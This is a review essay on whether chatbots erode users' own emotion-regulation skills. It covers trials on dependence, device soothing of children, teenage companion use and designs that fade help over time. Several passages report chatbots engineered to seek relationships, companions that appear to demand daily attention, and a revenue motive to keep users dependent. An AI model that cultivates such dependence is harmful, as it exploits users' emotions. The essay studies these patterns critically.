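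*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), by OpenAI and MIT researchers, describes the same trial, so the two papers should not count as independent evidence. The earlier paper covers loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence and problematic use. A summary in MIT Media Lab's *OpenAI MIT research collaboration affective use and emotional wellbeing in ChatGPT* reports different results for personal conversations. At moderate levels of use, they were associated with more loneliness but less emotional dependence and problematic use. Non-personal conversations tended to increase emotional dependence, especially among heavy users.

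So the group whose preferences moved most towards AI was not the group that became most dependent on it. This makes sense if preference and dependence are different things. Anna might come to prefer the chatbot for personal matters because it is good at them, yet feel no distress on a day without it. Someone who uses it for every email might feel lost without it, even if they never discuss anything personal with it.

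Preference is an even less direct measure of how well people regulate their own emotions. The participants said whom they would choose to talk to, but nobody tested how they handled an upsetting event alone or recorded whom they actually turned to. If Anna now prefers the chatbot, she may still cope alone as well as before, or even better if she learned something from it.

### Wanting a chatbot more and liking it less

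Whether people become attached to a chatbot may depend on how much it acts as if it wants to be their friend. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) varied the strength of this behavior in small steps.

A language model represents text internally as long lists of numbers, called activations. The researchers found a direction in these numbers, *v*, that corresponds to relationship-seeking: humour, simulated emotion, claims of lived experience, confiding in the user and showing interest in them. They then added a multiple of it while the model was writing:

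**new activations = original activations + λ × *v***

With λ at 0, the model (Llama-3.1-70B) behaves as usual. At +1 it is at its warmest and tries hardest to build a relationship, and at −1 it is cold and formal. Researchers call *v* a steering vector, where "steering" refers to changing the model's behavior, not the user's mood. Participants can get a chatbot to drop a written instruction to be friendly, but they can't easily override a change to its activations.

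The team made five versions between −1 and +1 and randomly assigned them to 2,028 British adults, who talked to them for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The team also randomized whether people discussed emotional and personal matters or British policy, and whether the chatbot could draw on their earlier conversations. This memory mostly made no difference. In a second trial, 1,506 people had a single conversation and answered questions a month later, bringing the total to 3,534.

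People rated the relationship-seeking versions about 7 points out of 100 more engaging than the cold ones, but ratings peaked at a λ of about 0.5 and fell at higher values. Attachment, seeing the chatbot as a friend, and wanting AI companionship in future also peaked there. Kirk and colleagues compare this pattern to the unease people feel about robots that look almost human.

They also tested 100 models released from 2023 to 2025 and found that the typical 2025 model corresponded to a λ of about 0.28. If this is right, ordinary chatbots were already fairly close to the dose that produced the most attachment. The comparison is approximate because it relies on another language model's ratings of how relationship-seeking each model's answers were.

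The effects also changed over the month. Psychologists distinguish liking an experience from wanting it, since someone can keep reaching for crisps after they have stopped enjoying them. In the first conversation, the relationship-seeking versions were about 11 points more engaging than the cold ones. By the twentieth, the difference was 4 points. People also became sadder when conversations ended, by about 2 points a week on average, and this increase was slightly faster with the relationship-seeking versions. They felt less understood as the weeks passed.

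This complicates Zillmann's account, in which people go back to whatever relieved their last bad mood. The relationship-seeking versions left people in a slightly better mood than the cold ones, by 2.5 points on a 100-point scale, but this benefit shrank over the month. On Zillmann's account alone, we might expect people to want the chatbot less as it relieved them less.

The rise in sadness is hard to interpret, though, because most of it came in the last week, when participants were about to lose daily access. People may be a little sad at the end of any pleasant routine. At the end of the study, 44% chose to say goodbye to the chatbot, and the odds of a goodbye were about twice those after a single conversation. But the relationship-seeking versions did not clearly get more goodbyes than the cold ones, so some of the goodbyes may have been politeness.

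Kirk and colleagues also sorted participants into four profiles according to whether their liking and wanting rose or fell. For 23.0% of participants, wanting rose while liking fell, which the researchers treat as a sign that dependency is forming. They would expect one more person with this profile for every 23 people who talked to a relationship-seeking version instead of a cold one. Among people who also discussed emotional topics, they would expect one more for every 11.

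One in 23 is a difference of about four percentage points. Together with the paper's odds ratio, it implies that roughly 21% of people with a cold chatbot had the profile, compared with 25% of people with a relationship-seeking one. So most people who had the profile with a relationship-seeking chatbot would probably have had it with a cold one too. The four profiles cover everyone, so they can also include people whose feelings changed only slightly.

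Reliance depended more on the topic of conversation than on the chatbot's relationship-seeking. People who discussed emotional matters scored 8.6 points higher on reliance than those who discussed policy, while relationship-seeking added only 2.7 points. Some of the gap between topics may come from the questions used to measure reliance, which included wanting to discuss one's problems with the AI and acting on its advice. These fit emotional conversations better than policy ones.

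A month of conversations with a relationship-seeking chatbot neither improved nor harmed people's emotional or social health compared with a cold one. People who discussed emotional matters had slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed policy, by 0.06 standard deviations. But they were no worse off than people who had just one conversation, while those who discussed policy were better off than that group. The researchers suggest that people who had emotional conversations may have missed a benefit rather than been harmed. The comparison with the single-conversation group is weaker evidence because the researchers didn't randomly assign people between the two trials.

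Kirk and colleagues did not test how well people recovered alone after being deliberately upset. A questionnaire about depression, anxiety and well-being would probably miss a small decline in someone's ability to regulate their emotions, particularly if they had an easy month.

### Talking to a chatbot or keeping a journal

In *How Consistent Friendlike Conversation with AI Companions Influences Our Attitudes and Perceptions*, Ho, Hu and colleagues (2026) had 52 university students in Singapore spend five evenings chatting with ChatGPT as a friend and five evenings writing a journal, which people might do instead of telling a chatbot about their day. Each session lasted at least five minutes. About half the students started with the chatbot and the rest with the journal, and everyone had two days off in between.

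The students' dependence on generative AI was nearly the same after both weeks, at 2.66 out of 5 after chatting and 2.61 after journaling. This result was about five times as likely if there was no difference as it was under the researchers' alternative hypothesis (a Bayes factor of about 5). This is moderate evidence that five short, friendly chats don't make people dependent.

The experiment provides less evidence about longer use. Its questionnaire asked about generative AI in general, including looking forward to using it and feeling unsettled without it, so a student who used it for coursework could score high in both weeks. If chatting in the first week had made some students more dependent, and this lasted through the two days off, their scores after journaling would have risen too. Ho and colleagues took no measurements before the experiment, so they couldn't check whether this happened.

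The students also reported slightly higher self-esteem after journaling than after chatting, at 2.72 against 2.63 on a four-point scale. This was the only clear difference among the many well-being measures the researchers explored, so it may be due to chance. Journaling was no better or worse than chatting for mood, stress or loneliness.

### When a companion changes

Distress when access ends is part of emotional dependence, but researchers can't ethically take a chatbot away from someone who seems to depend on it just to study the effects. Companies sometimes cause a similar loss when they update their products.

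*Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026), a *Harvard Gazette* article, covers a study by Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and his colleagues of two chatbot updates. In February 2023, the companion app Replika abruptly removed its chatbots' erotic roleplay. In August 2025, OpenAI introduced GPT-5, which users reportedly found colder than the previous model. The researchers classified 54,861 Reddit posts from the 30 days before and after each change. The share of negative posts rose from 13% to 38% on the Replika forum and from 20% to 33% on the ChatGPT forum.

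People also get angry when a company removes a feature they paid for, so negative posts alone don't show attachment. But posts expressing sadness and anger about loss also rose, and some users wrote that their chatbot was gone or had become someone else. About 20% of posts about this kind of loss on the Replika forum, and 15% on the ChatGPT forum, also mentioned mental health, with words such as "depressed" or "can't cope".

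These reactions come from people who post on forums, and unhappy people may have posted more after the updates. De Freitas expects such users to react more strongly than average. He also says that attachment to an AI can make people feel secure and more resilient, so it is not a problem in itself. He is concerned that a company's decision can hurt people who have become attached.

Some dependence may have little to do with relief. According to *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, people who depend on Replika often see it as having needs that they must attend to. *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?* describes companion chatbots that appear to need the user to check on them every day. A person might therefore open the app out of something like duty, on good days as well as bad ones. This would not be emotion regulation unless the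 person began to feel guilty about neglecting the chatbot and used the app to ease that guilt.

### How many people are dependent

The most widely quoted figure, that 0.15% of weekly ChatGPT users show signs of heightened emotional attachment, comes from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). Gizmodo calculated in *OpenAI data shows hundreds of thousands of users display signs* that this meant about 1.2 million people and 5.4 million messages a week at the time.

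That is only four or five such messages per person. Someone could send that many in one bad evening, so we can't tell from the weekly figure how many people have a lasting problem. If the same people appeared every week, about 1.2 million would show these signs over a year. The number would be far higher if different people appeared each week, but few of them would be dependent.

The figure is also about 150 times smaller than the 23% in Kirk and colleagues' study. The two don't contradict each other, because the studies used different methods. OpenAI looked for signs in what people happened to write, so it could miss people who were sad to lose a chatbot but never told it. Kirk and colleagues asked people about their feelings every week and counted even small changes in the wrong direction. Neither figure estimates emotional dependence, because neither study established that people had neglected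 other activities or relationships.

Surveys also don't settle how often chatbots cause dependence. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe the evidence on companion chatbots as mixed. Some studies link heavy use to more loneliness and emotional dependence, while others find less loneliness or no measurable effect. People who are already lonely may use companion chatbots more, which would produce the link even if the chatbots did no harm.

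### Whether to call it addiction

Some researchers go further and speak of addiction. In *Chatbot relational dependence and psychosis risk*, Treuer and Incze (2026) propose treating intense chatbot use as a possible behavioural addiction, the category that includes gambling. They are particularly concerned that it could destabilise people already vulnerable to psychosis. In *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction*, Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026) distinguish people who escape into roleplay, people who treat the chatbot as a companion, and people who can't stop asking it questions. Only the first two types seem close to what Anna does on the train.

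Others think the addiction label is premature. *People are not becoming "AIholic"* points out that new technologies have often caused moral panics, and that researchers had already adapted criteria for drug and alcohol problems into at least four ChatGPT addiction scales. It argues that the label requires convincing evidence of impaired control and negative consequences, among other things, and not just frequent or habitual use. The scoping review *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?* found that some researchers apply psychiatric criteria for behavioural addictions to AI use, although social chatbot addiction is not an official diagnosis.

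Criteria of this kind can wrongly suggest addiction when the thing people depend on behaves like a companion. Common ones are salience (it is often on your mind), tolerance (you need more for the same effect) and withdrawal (you feel bad without it). When Anna's best friend moves abroad, Anna thinks about her a lot and is miserable for weeks, but nobody would call Anna an addict. The reactions to Replika's update are similarly hard to classify, because what looks like withdrawal could equally be grief. *Problematic use of generative artificial intelligence chatbots* compares users' grief and anger to withdrawal, while acknowledging that they may not be clinically diagnosable.

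The experiments partly support the addiction view, since wanting a chatbot more while liking it less resembles what happens with drugs. But a larger dose of a drug usually makes dependence worse, whereas in Kirk and colleagues' trial the warmest chatbot produced less attachment than a moderately warm one. They also found no harm to health from the chatbot's warmth. For typical users, the evidence falls well short of showing addiction. Addiction may still be the right word for a few people, such as those who say they have tried to stop and couldn't, but experiments on the general population will include too few of them to tell.

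For Anna's ability to handle a quarrel, the label matters less than it seems, because dependence and erosion can occur separately. Detecting erosion requires a test of what people can do alone. Doctors have faced such a test: Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which clinicians became 6% worse at detecting tumours without AI three months after they began to have its help. No chatbot experiment here followed unaided emotion regulation for even a day:

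| Evidence | Relief | Reliance | Dependence | Unaided regulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang | Feelings before and after the chat | Felt need and intentions | No | Recovery from a written setback, minutes later |
| Shi and colleagues, five-minute chats | No, only ratings of the conversation | Choice of partner next time | No | No |
| The 28-day trial with OpenAI | Not among the outcomes described here | Preferred partner for personal issues | Questionnaires on dependence and problematic use | No |
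| Kirk and colleagues | Mood before and after each chat | Bringing problems to the AI, acting on its advice | In part: sadness when chats ended | No |
| Ho and colleagues | No, only mood after each week | No | Questionnaire on generative AI in general | No |
| De Freitas's Reddit posts | No | No | In part: distress after an update | No |
| OpenAI's weekly figure | No | No | In part: signs of attachment in messages | No |

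## Children and adolescents who are still learning to regulate emotion

The participants in those experiments were adults who had been calming themselves down for years before they used a chatbot. Children are still learning how, so a system that soothes them could harm them without weakening any skill they already have. Like 15-year-old Dan in the earlier table, they might still improve, but more slowly, and nobody watching them would notice a problem.

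### From being soothed to soothing oneself

Newborns can do very little about distress. According to *Child Distress Expression and Regulation Behaviors*, they close their eyes, turn their heads by reflex, suck, and cry, which brings a caregiver. *Effects of Maternal Depression and Sensitivity on Infant Emotion Regulation* places the first deliberate attempts to manage distress at around five or six months, when infants start to soothe or distract themselves or signal for help.

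Caregivers do much of the teaching after that. *Conceptualizing Emotion Regulation and Coregulation as Family-Level Phenomena* (Paley and Hajal, 2022) describes how caregivers comfort a child until the child is ready to explore again, put feelings into words ("I think you got scared when the dog ran up to you"), and demonstrate strategies such as reappraisal. As children spend more time away from home, caregivers help before and after an event instead of during it. A parent might discuss a teenager's disagreement with a friend beforehand or that evening, but the teenager has to get through it alone.

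Children's own language also helps them regulate emotion. *Emotion-specific vocabulary is associated with preschoolers' emotion knowledge and behavioral emotion regulation* cites a study that followed children from 18 to 48 months. Children whose language developed faster went on to have milder, shorter bouts of anger when they had to wait, partly because they asked for support or distracted themselves.

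A child who starts asking for help more often is not necessarily falling behind in learning to regulate emotion. Ponzetti, Spinelli and colleagues (2023), in *Emotion Regulation in Toddlerhood*, filmed 42 toddlers at 24 months and again at 30 months while an experimenter took away a toy they were enjoying and left it in sight but out of reach. The toddlers tried to get their mother's attention more often at 30 months than at 24, though the researchers used a different toy each time, which may explain some of the change.

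Distraction is also a normal part of learning to regulate emotion. Ruhr University Bochum describes research in which small children watched someone use a toy as a distraction during a wait and learned to do the same. They can then use this strategy again at nursery. If a father hands over a tablet at the first wail, the child also calms down, but the father has noticed the emotion, chosen the strategy and carried it out.

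### Calming young children with devices

Konok, Binet and colleagues (2024), in *Cure for tantrums?*, studied whether letting upset children use media to calm down makes a difference over time. They surveyed 265 parents in Nova Scotia twice, about a year apart, starting when the children were three and a half on average. Based on the parents' reports, they grouped them into 100 who did this regularly or frequently and 165 who did it rarely or never.

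Parents also rated their child's anger, effortful control and impulsivity on seven-point scales. Anger covered how strongly and how long the child reacted to frustrations such as having to go to bed. Effortful control meant concentrating and holding back impulses, and impulsivity meant rushing into things. The analysis adjusted for the child's earlier score on each trait, and for screen time, parental stress, income, education and other factors.

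| Trait | Difference a year later in children whose parents regularly used devices to calm them | Did the child's earlier score predict more of this device use later? |
|---|---|---|
| Anger | 0.30 points higher | Possibly, but it could be chance (p = 0.094) |
| Effortful control | 0.18 points lower | No |
| Impulsivity | No clear difference | No |

The paper provides only weak evidence that a difficult temperament led parents to use devices more, although its abstract presents this as a finding. The two clear differences are small, about a quarter of a standard deviation for anger and a fifth for effortful control.

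Slower growth in effortful control can go unnoticed. Scores rose by an average of 0.17 points over the year. The results imply that an otherwise average child would gain about 0.24 points if the parents rarely used devices for calming and about 0.06 if they regularly did. Parents in the second group would see a child who concentrated about as well as before, so they would have little reason to think anything was wrong.

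An American study had similar results, at least for some children. Jenny Radesky and colleagues followed 422 children aged three to five for six months, finishing just before the pandemic. Mostafavi reports in *Frequently using digital devices to soothe young children may backfire* that children whose parents often calmed them with devices showed more signs of emotional dysregulation, such as sudden changes of mood. The association was strongest in boys and in children who already reacted intensely. HealthDay (2022) adds that in boys, being calmed with devices three months into the study was associated with higher emotional reactivity at six months.

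*Problematic Digital Technology Use Measures in Children Aged 0 to 6 Years*, a scoping review, reports that Radesky's team found a relation between tablet use and outbursts in both directions in these groups. Children who have more outbursts may get the tablet more often, and if they then get less practice at calming down, they may have more outbursts. Radesky points out that parents lose practice as well. The tablet brings them quick relief, so they have less reason to try other ways of calming the child.

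Other studies disagree about which children are affected, or whether any are. Konok and colleagues cite an earlier study in which calming children with devices preceded more negative emotion only in those who had shown little at first, nearly the opposite of Radesky's pattern. The scoping review describes a study that found no relation between calming children with devices during lockdowns and their later behaviour problems.

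### What parents' reports cannot settle

In Konok's study, the same parent reported both the device use and the child's temper. A worn-out parent may hand over a phone more often and also find the same tantrum worse. Konok and colleagues adjusted for stress, but also measured it by asking that parent. Parents who regularly used devices for calming may also have been more likely to drop out (they made up 52% of those who left and 38% of those who stayed). The first survey took place during a lockdown, when families had few alternatives.

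Temperament is harder to rule out. Adjusting for the first year's anger score helps, but six questions measure a child's temper only roughly. If some children were angrier than their scores showed, their parents may have used devices more for that reason, and the children would still have been angrier a year later. *Emotional Reactivity and Behavioral Problems in Preschoolers* found that emotional reactivity predicted behaviour problems much more strongly than screen time did, so even small unmeasured differences in temperament could produce effects as small as Konok's.

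Neither study tested how well children calmed down without a device. Researchers could test whether the device was responsible by randomly assigning some families to soothe their children in another way for several months. They could then film all the children losing a toy, as Ponzetti and colleagues did.

These studies also concern devices, not AI that selects content by mood. A parent decided when to hand over the device, and the child may have watched the same cartoon every time. Software that found the most calming video for each child might end tantrums sooner and leave even less time to practice regulating emotion. But a system that talks, unlike most cartoons, could help a child name the feeling as parents do. These studies can't show which effect would be larger.

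### Does validation keep young users dependent?

Jiao, Murali and Afroogh (2026), in *AI Empathy Erodes Cognitive Autonomy in Younger Users*, argue that chatbots are risky for young people because adults judge which replies are good. Suppose a teenager writes that everyone at school hates her. One reply acknowledges how painful that must be, and another asks what happened and whether there could be a different explanation. Jiao and colleagues say adult raters prefer the comforting reply because it shows empathy and is less likely to seem dismissive. The raters don't find out whether the teenager can calm herself six months later.

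Training on these ratings makes comforting replies more common. The teenager then returns for comfort whenever she is upset and doesn't learn to reappraise what upset her. Jiao and colleagues call the result "developmental dependency", meaning that her ability to regulate emotion depends on continued access to the chatbot instead of becoming a skill of her own.

This position paper has no data on children. It cites good evidence that raters favour replies that agree with the user's beliefs, but gives no figures on how they judge replies to upset teenagers. It also relies on the idea of desirable difficulties, that people remember and apply more when learning takes effort, and assumes that this holds for emotion.

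Jiao and colleagues also contrast validation with growth more sharply than research on families does. Paley and Hajal suggest that when parents respond supportively to a child's distress, the child may be better able to use their own strategies and more open to help. So the problem is probably validation that leads to neither, as with Wang's reassuring chatbot, rather than validation itself.

The remedy that Jiao and colleagues propose partly misses this distinction. They would subtract a penalty during training when the emotional tone of a reply is too similar to the user's:

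**reward = helpfulness − λ × max(0, similarity − τ)**

The paper suggests penalizing only similarity above a threshold, τ, of 0.3 and setting λ, the size of the penalty, at 0.1. But tone is a poor guide to whether a reply teaches anything. "That sounds miserable. What do you think she meant?" could be penalized for sounding sad, while a cheerful "Just avoid her, you'll be fine!" could escape the penalty. The paper also proposes written principles for judging replies, such as asking what the user has already tried before offering reassurance, and these seem more promising.

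Jiao and colleagues call the same training harmless for adults, because adults have already learned to regulate their emotions and the AI only adds to what they can do. In the simple model of decline described earlier, this means assuming that skills never fade from disuse, which nobody has established. They also argue that people become less competent at regulating emotion when a system does it for them. If that is true of people in general, adults are at risk too.

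Evidence from other fields also counts against the premise. In both the study of clinicians detecting tumours and the vitamin pill experiment, adults got worse at something they could already do, although neither tested how people handle everyday upsets. Paley and Hajal add that emotion regulation keeps changing into adulthood, so there is no clear age at which the skill is complete.

A weaker version of the premise is more plausible. If Anna gives up her chatbot, she can go back to whatever got her through quarrels before she had it, while Dan may have much less to go back to. But he spends his school days among people who annoy him, often without a phone, so he probably gets a good deal of practice at managing his emotions.

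### Teenagers and companion chatbots

There is little direct evidence on teenagers. *Adolescents & Anthropomorphic AI* (2026) notes that reports of dependence and lost skills come from younger adults and do not necessarily apply to adolescents. The youngest adolescents may form stronger attachments to chatbots. *I am here for you* (2025) cites research suggesting that adolescents under 15 are especially likely to attribute human qualities to chatbots, and that some describe them as friends much like their human ones.

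The most detailed accounts come from Reddit. Namvarpour, Chang and Razi (2026), in *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, analysed 3,930 posts about AI chatbots, probably written by teenagers. One user had a panic attack after waking up to find the site unavailable. Another couldn't bear to wait for access to return and built a replacement. A third used a chatbot almost every day while giving up sleep, schoolwork and contact with people. A fourth felt guilty about pursuing someone at school because it seemed to hurt the chatbot, even though they knew the chatbot wasn't real.

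These accounts contain all the elements of emotional dependence, but they come from different posts, so we can't tell how many users had all of them at once. Distress at an outage is also not evidence that the chatbot eroded a user's ability to regulate emotion. The user who panicked may have turned to the chatbot because they already had panic attacks.

Other users described benefits. One tried out different pronouns with a chatbot because it felt less awkward than doing so with a person. Another practised romantic conversations and then had the confidence to confess to a crush. We would expect skills to carry over like this into life without the chatbot if it were supporting the user's own abilities. One user had relied on an app to manage their mental health and lost access when the company restricted its use by minors.

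Namvarpour and colleagues selected posts in a way that made distress likely to appear. They searched 895,600 posts from 260 communities for keywords, giving extra weight to combinations such as attachment with distress. A language model then classified whether each writer was between 13 and 17, based on the text. In a test on 1,000 posts, about 95% of those it labelled as teenage were labelled correctly, but it missed about a quarter of the teenage posts, and nobody verified the writers' ages. Finally, the model extracted passages, with instructions to prioritise topics such as dependence and difficulty stopping. Teenagers who were not upset by an outage also had little reason to post about it. The accounts therefore show what some users experience, but not how common it is.

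*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a trial suggesting that daily use of an AI companion need not be especially habit-forming. Researchers randomly assigned 183 people to chat with a companion or play word games every day for 21 days. Four weeks after the study, the word games had proved more habit-forming. But assigned chatting may be quite different from a lonely teenager's use of a companion late at night.

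Phone use in general looks more benign when researchers ask teenagers about it as it happens. For *Real-world adolescent smartphone use is associated with improvements in mood*, Minich and Moreno (2024) texted American 12- to 17-year-olds at 30 random times over six days and analysed the replies of 191 of them. Each text asked them to rate their mood from 1 to 7 and say whether they were already on their phone, which they were 47% of the time. Their moods were about a third of a point higher when they were already on the phone. At those times, they also rated their current mood about half a point higher than their mood before picking up the phone.

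This fits Zillmann's idea that people use media to improve their moods, and Minich and Moreno suggest that doing so may sometimes be a healthy way to cope. The finding doesn't contradict the Reddit accounts, since a teenager can feel better during every session and still panic when the site goes down. The study ended in March 2020, before ChatGPT existed, and covered all teenage phone use.

It also doesn't show that phones caused the better moods. The teenagers had to remember how they felt before picking up the phone, and someone who expects a phone to help may remember feeling worse than they actually did. Many of the texts they received when they weren't using their phones may also have arrived during class.

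## How a system can build the user's own capacity, and how to test it

Parents do less for a child as the child learns to do more, and a chatbot could likewise help its users less as they learn to manage their emotions themselves. Help that lets a learner do something they can't yet do alone is called scaffolding, and its gradual withdrawal is called fading. The tools researchers have tested so far mostly provide help without withdrawing it, and very few studies have checked whether people cope better afterwards without the tool.

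### From naming options to staying out

Suppose Anna's coworker snaps at her several times over a few months. A chatbot that faded its help might respond like this:

1. The first time, it names some options. Anna could apologise for her half of the quarrel, look for another explanation of the coworker's temper, or put the matter aside until morning. She picks one, and the chatbot helps her do it.
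2. The next time, it prompts her without listing anything. It might ask what else was going on in the office that day. If she gets stuck, it gives her a hint rather than an answer.
3. Later, it asks only what she is going to try, and the next day it asks how that went.
4. Eventually it stays out. Anna deals with the coworker herself, and the chatbot doesn't message her to ask how she is. She can still open it if she wants to.

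At first, Anna only chooses from a list, so the chatbot does much of the work of selecting a strategy and carrying it out. By the third step she does both, and the next day's question prompts her to monitor the result. In the last step she does all this with the coworker in front of her, which she can't practise in a chat.

The pace should depend on how Anna is doing rather than on a fixed schedule. A simple rule would be to move her to the next step after she has managed two quarrels at the current one, and back a step when she gets stuck or is much more upset than usual. For a different kind of trouble, such as a parent's illness, she would start again at the first step. None of the tools described below takes users through all four steps.

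### Who writes the reappraisal

If the chatbot tells Anna that the coworker probably had a deadline, she may feel better, but she hasn't practised finding an explanation herself. In *The Facilitative Effects of Creative Cognitive Reappraisal on Teachers' Emotion Regulation*, Chen, Yao and colleagues (2025) make a similar criticism of laboratory experiments, arguing that reading a ready-made reappraisal is closer to comprehension than to using the strategy. In *Evaluating an LLM-Powered Chatbot for Cognitive Restructuring* (2025), a mental health professional who reviewed such a chatbot said that leading questions are sometimes necessary, but that it is more effective "if the client can get there first".

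Bhattacharjee, Suh and colleagues (2026), in *User Perceptions of an LLM-Based Chatbot for Cognitive Reappraisal of Stress*, tested a chatbot that leaves the writing to the user. It asks 11 questions. The first seven cover the situation, the most troubling thought, the feeling it causes and what the person then does or avoids. The last four ask:

- whether the trigger justifies such strong thoughts and feelings
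- how seeing it as a challenge rather than a threat would change the person's response
- what new perspectives they could adopt
- how this might affect their reactions to similar challenges

The chatbot acknowledges the user's answers and asks for missing details, but its instructions forbid it to suggest a reframing. The question about challenge and threat comes close to doing so, though, because it leads the user toward a particular reinterpretation of the event.

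A hundred employees of a large American technology company used the chatbot once. Their stress about the situation fell by 0.29 points on a five-point scale. The study had no comparison group, so describing the problem may by itself have caused the fall. Bhattacharjee and colleagues did not test how anyone handled a later problem.

On the Mental Health America website, people can enter a negative thought, and a language model suggests which "thinking traps" it may contain, such as imagining the worst case. The model then offers three alternative thoughts, and the user picks one, edits it or writes their own. According to *Facilitating Self-Guided Mental Health Interventions Through Human-Language Model Interaction* (2023), 67% of 1,922 users said the activity had taught them how to deal with future negative thoughts. They answered immediately after using it, so this measures confidence rather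 than skill. Across the whole project, 64% of the people who agreed to take part left before the final survey, and those who stayed were probably more satisfied.

In this study, greater relief did not mean greater reported learning. People who began with an emotion stronger than 7 out of 10 reported more than twice as much relief as the others (2.13 points against 0.95), partly because their emotions had more room to weaken. But they rated their learning lower (3.14 out of 5 against 3.57). The researchers also randomly gave half of one group of users the option of asking the AI for more specific suggestions. This raised average relief from 1.77 to 2.19 points but made no clear difference to reported learning. Adding definitions of the thinking traps and tips for overcoming them made no clear difference to learning either.

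An older experiment, *An Experimental Study on the Effectiveness of Disclosing Stressful Life Events*, bears more directly on who should do the reappraising. Some participants wrote about a bad experience by reappraising it and others by expressing their deepest emotions. Everyone then received a supportive message. Those who had reappraised the event themselves ended up with lower negative emotion whichever message they got. A message that reappraised the event mainly helped those who had only expressed their emotions. So reappraising the event themselves seems to have made people less dependent on a good reply, at least for that event and that day.

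A chatbot can still suggest a reappraisal sometimes. One person who tried an early version of the Mental Health America system found it hard to think of alternatives in the moment. A suggestion can give such a person somewhere to start if it fits their situation. In *Rewriting the Self* (2026), one participant dismissed the AI's reframing as "empty talk" because the core of his problem was outside his control.

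People can also practise by writing reappraisals for others. *Helping Others Regulate Emotion Predicts Increased Regulation of One's Own Emotions* (Doré, 2017) reports a three-week study of an online platform where people could share their problems or respond to other people's. Those who helped more became less depressed, and their greater use of reappraisal in daily life statistically accounted for this. But they chose how much to help, and people who were already recovering may have had more energy for it. *Understanding the benefits of extrinsic emotion regulation in depression* describes stronger evidence from an online programme with control groups, in which people who helped strangers reappraise became less distressed. A chatbot could therefore ask Anna what she would say to a friend in her position before it discusses her quarrel.

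### Trials of tools that teach

In *Efficacy of digital technologies aimed at enhancing emotion regulation skills*, Jadhakhan, Blake and colleagues (2022) found ten studies of apps, websites and virtual reality, including four randomised trials. Most were small and relied on people's own reports, and some of the tools only tracked moods without teaching any strategy. They call the evidence encouraging, but as they describe the studies, none clearly tested how well people recovered from a new upset without the tool.

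Several of them came no closer than a questionnaire about difficulties with emotion regulation. In one, 91 people with brain injuries attended 24 online classes and still reported fewer difficulties than before at a 12-week follow-up. However, trained professionals taught the classes by video, and there was no comparison group. In another, 169 young people received an app for managing their moods with music, either immediately or after a month's wait. After the first month, those who had the app were no better at regulating their emotions than those still waiting. Both groups later improved, but by then both had the app, so there was no longer a comparison group.

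Repeated practice might teach more than a single session. In *A Robot-Led Intervention for Emotion Regulation* (Laban, Wang and Gunes, 2025), 21 students talked to a small humanoid robot five times within two weeks. Each time, the robot asked about good things in the student's life and then about a difficulty. It then offered the first reappraisal, using the student's earlier answers to point out positive sides of the difficulty. It also asked a question to encourage reflection, and the student responded.

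After the fifth session, the students reported using reappraisal and acceptance more than at the start, but no change in rumination or self-blame. They filled in the questionnaire just after talking to the robot. Laban and colleagues had no control group and did not test the students later or without the robot. Moods improved during each session, but students did not clearly arrive at later sessions in better moods.

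The students also rated the robot higher each time for helping them understand and control their emotions. This could mean that their skills were growing, or that they could only manage with the robot there. *Examining State Affective and Cognitive Outcomes Following Brief Mobile Phone-Based Training Sessions* describes a measure with the same problem. People rate how effectively they can manage their feelings "with the program", so a high score could mean that the program supports their own ability or that it replaces it.

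Much larger samples don't solve this problem if people only report their moods inside the app. Athanas, McCorrison and colleagues (2019), in *Association Between Improvement in Baseline Mood and Long-Term Use*, analysed 13,393 users of the meditation app Stop, Breathe & Think who had each completed at least ten sessions. They estimated that the mood users reported on opening the app, before meditating, was 4% better after the tenth session and 6% better after the hundredth.

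This might mean that meditation had made people calmer in daily life, but users it didn't help had probably left before their tenth session. Others may have first opened the app during a crisis and later used it on ordinary mornings, which would improve their average mood on opening it even if they coped no better. The study had no control group, some of its authors worked for the company, and nobody measured how users handled an upset without the app.

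A few trials come closer to testing which effects last after the interaction ends. In *Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?*, Menzel, Schimpf and Bohné (2026) randomly assigned 254 adults who had been through a breakup to a survey alone or a survey and one conversation with a reappraisal chatbot. The chatbot group was less distressed a week later and, by a smaller margin, a month later. This is good evidence of lasting relief from one event, but people may have kept a helpful interpretation of that breakup without getting better at handling the next one.

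Marciniak, Shanahan and colleagues (2024), in *Burst versus continuous delivery design in digital mental health interventions*, tested a small amount of fading. For three weeks, 93 students used an app that asked them to recall stressful events and write three positive reappraisals of each. Half got no prompts in the second week. Their stress, anxiety and depression ended up about the same as the other group's, and only they came to find reappraising easier. But they could still open the app that week, and often did. The trial also had too few people to rule out a small disadvantage, and it didn't test how anyone handled a new upset.

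The clearest test of how people do without a tool comes from research on mindfulness. In *The impact of mindfulness apps on psychological processes of change*, people used an app for four weeks or stayed on a waiting list. In a laboratory, they then learned to fear a signal that came with something unpleasant, and afterwards learned that it was safe. When the researchers tested them again, less of the fear had returned in the app users than in the waiting-list group. This suggests that an app can improve something people do without it, although getting over a laboratory fear is very different from getting over a quarrel.

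### What users want to happen next

The young adults in *I Talked to an AI Chatbot, So What's Next?* mostly wanted the conversation to lead to something outside the chat. Some wanted an outline or a few phrases for a difficult talk with another person, but wanted to use their own words. One had used AI to draft messages disagreeing with her family and had memorized their structure. Another wanted the AI to invent situations and assess how she responded, because people don't always know what they are bad at.

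Several participants described something very close to fading. One wanted the chatbot to "take the training wheels off" and slowly step away. Another suggested that it stop answering when she kept asking the same question. These requests are not surprising, because the researchers had told participants that the learning plan in this scenario was meant to help them need AI less over time. The study also had only 17 participants, and what people say they want in an interview may differ from what they choose when they are upset.

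### Why a tool that teaches may be used less

Suppose Anna takes twelve upsets a month to a chatbot, and after it has taught her well for six months to handle them herself, she takes only three. On an engagement chart, this 75% fall looks the same as that of a user who found the chatbot useless. The company loses most of its advertising revenue from her, or if she pays a subscription, she may cancel it. It would keep her business if the chatbot soothed her equally well but taught her nothing.

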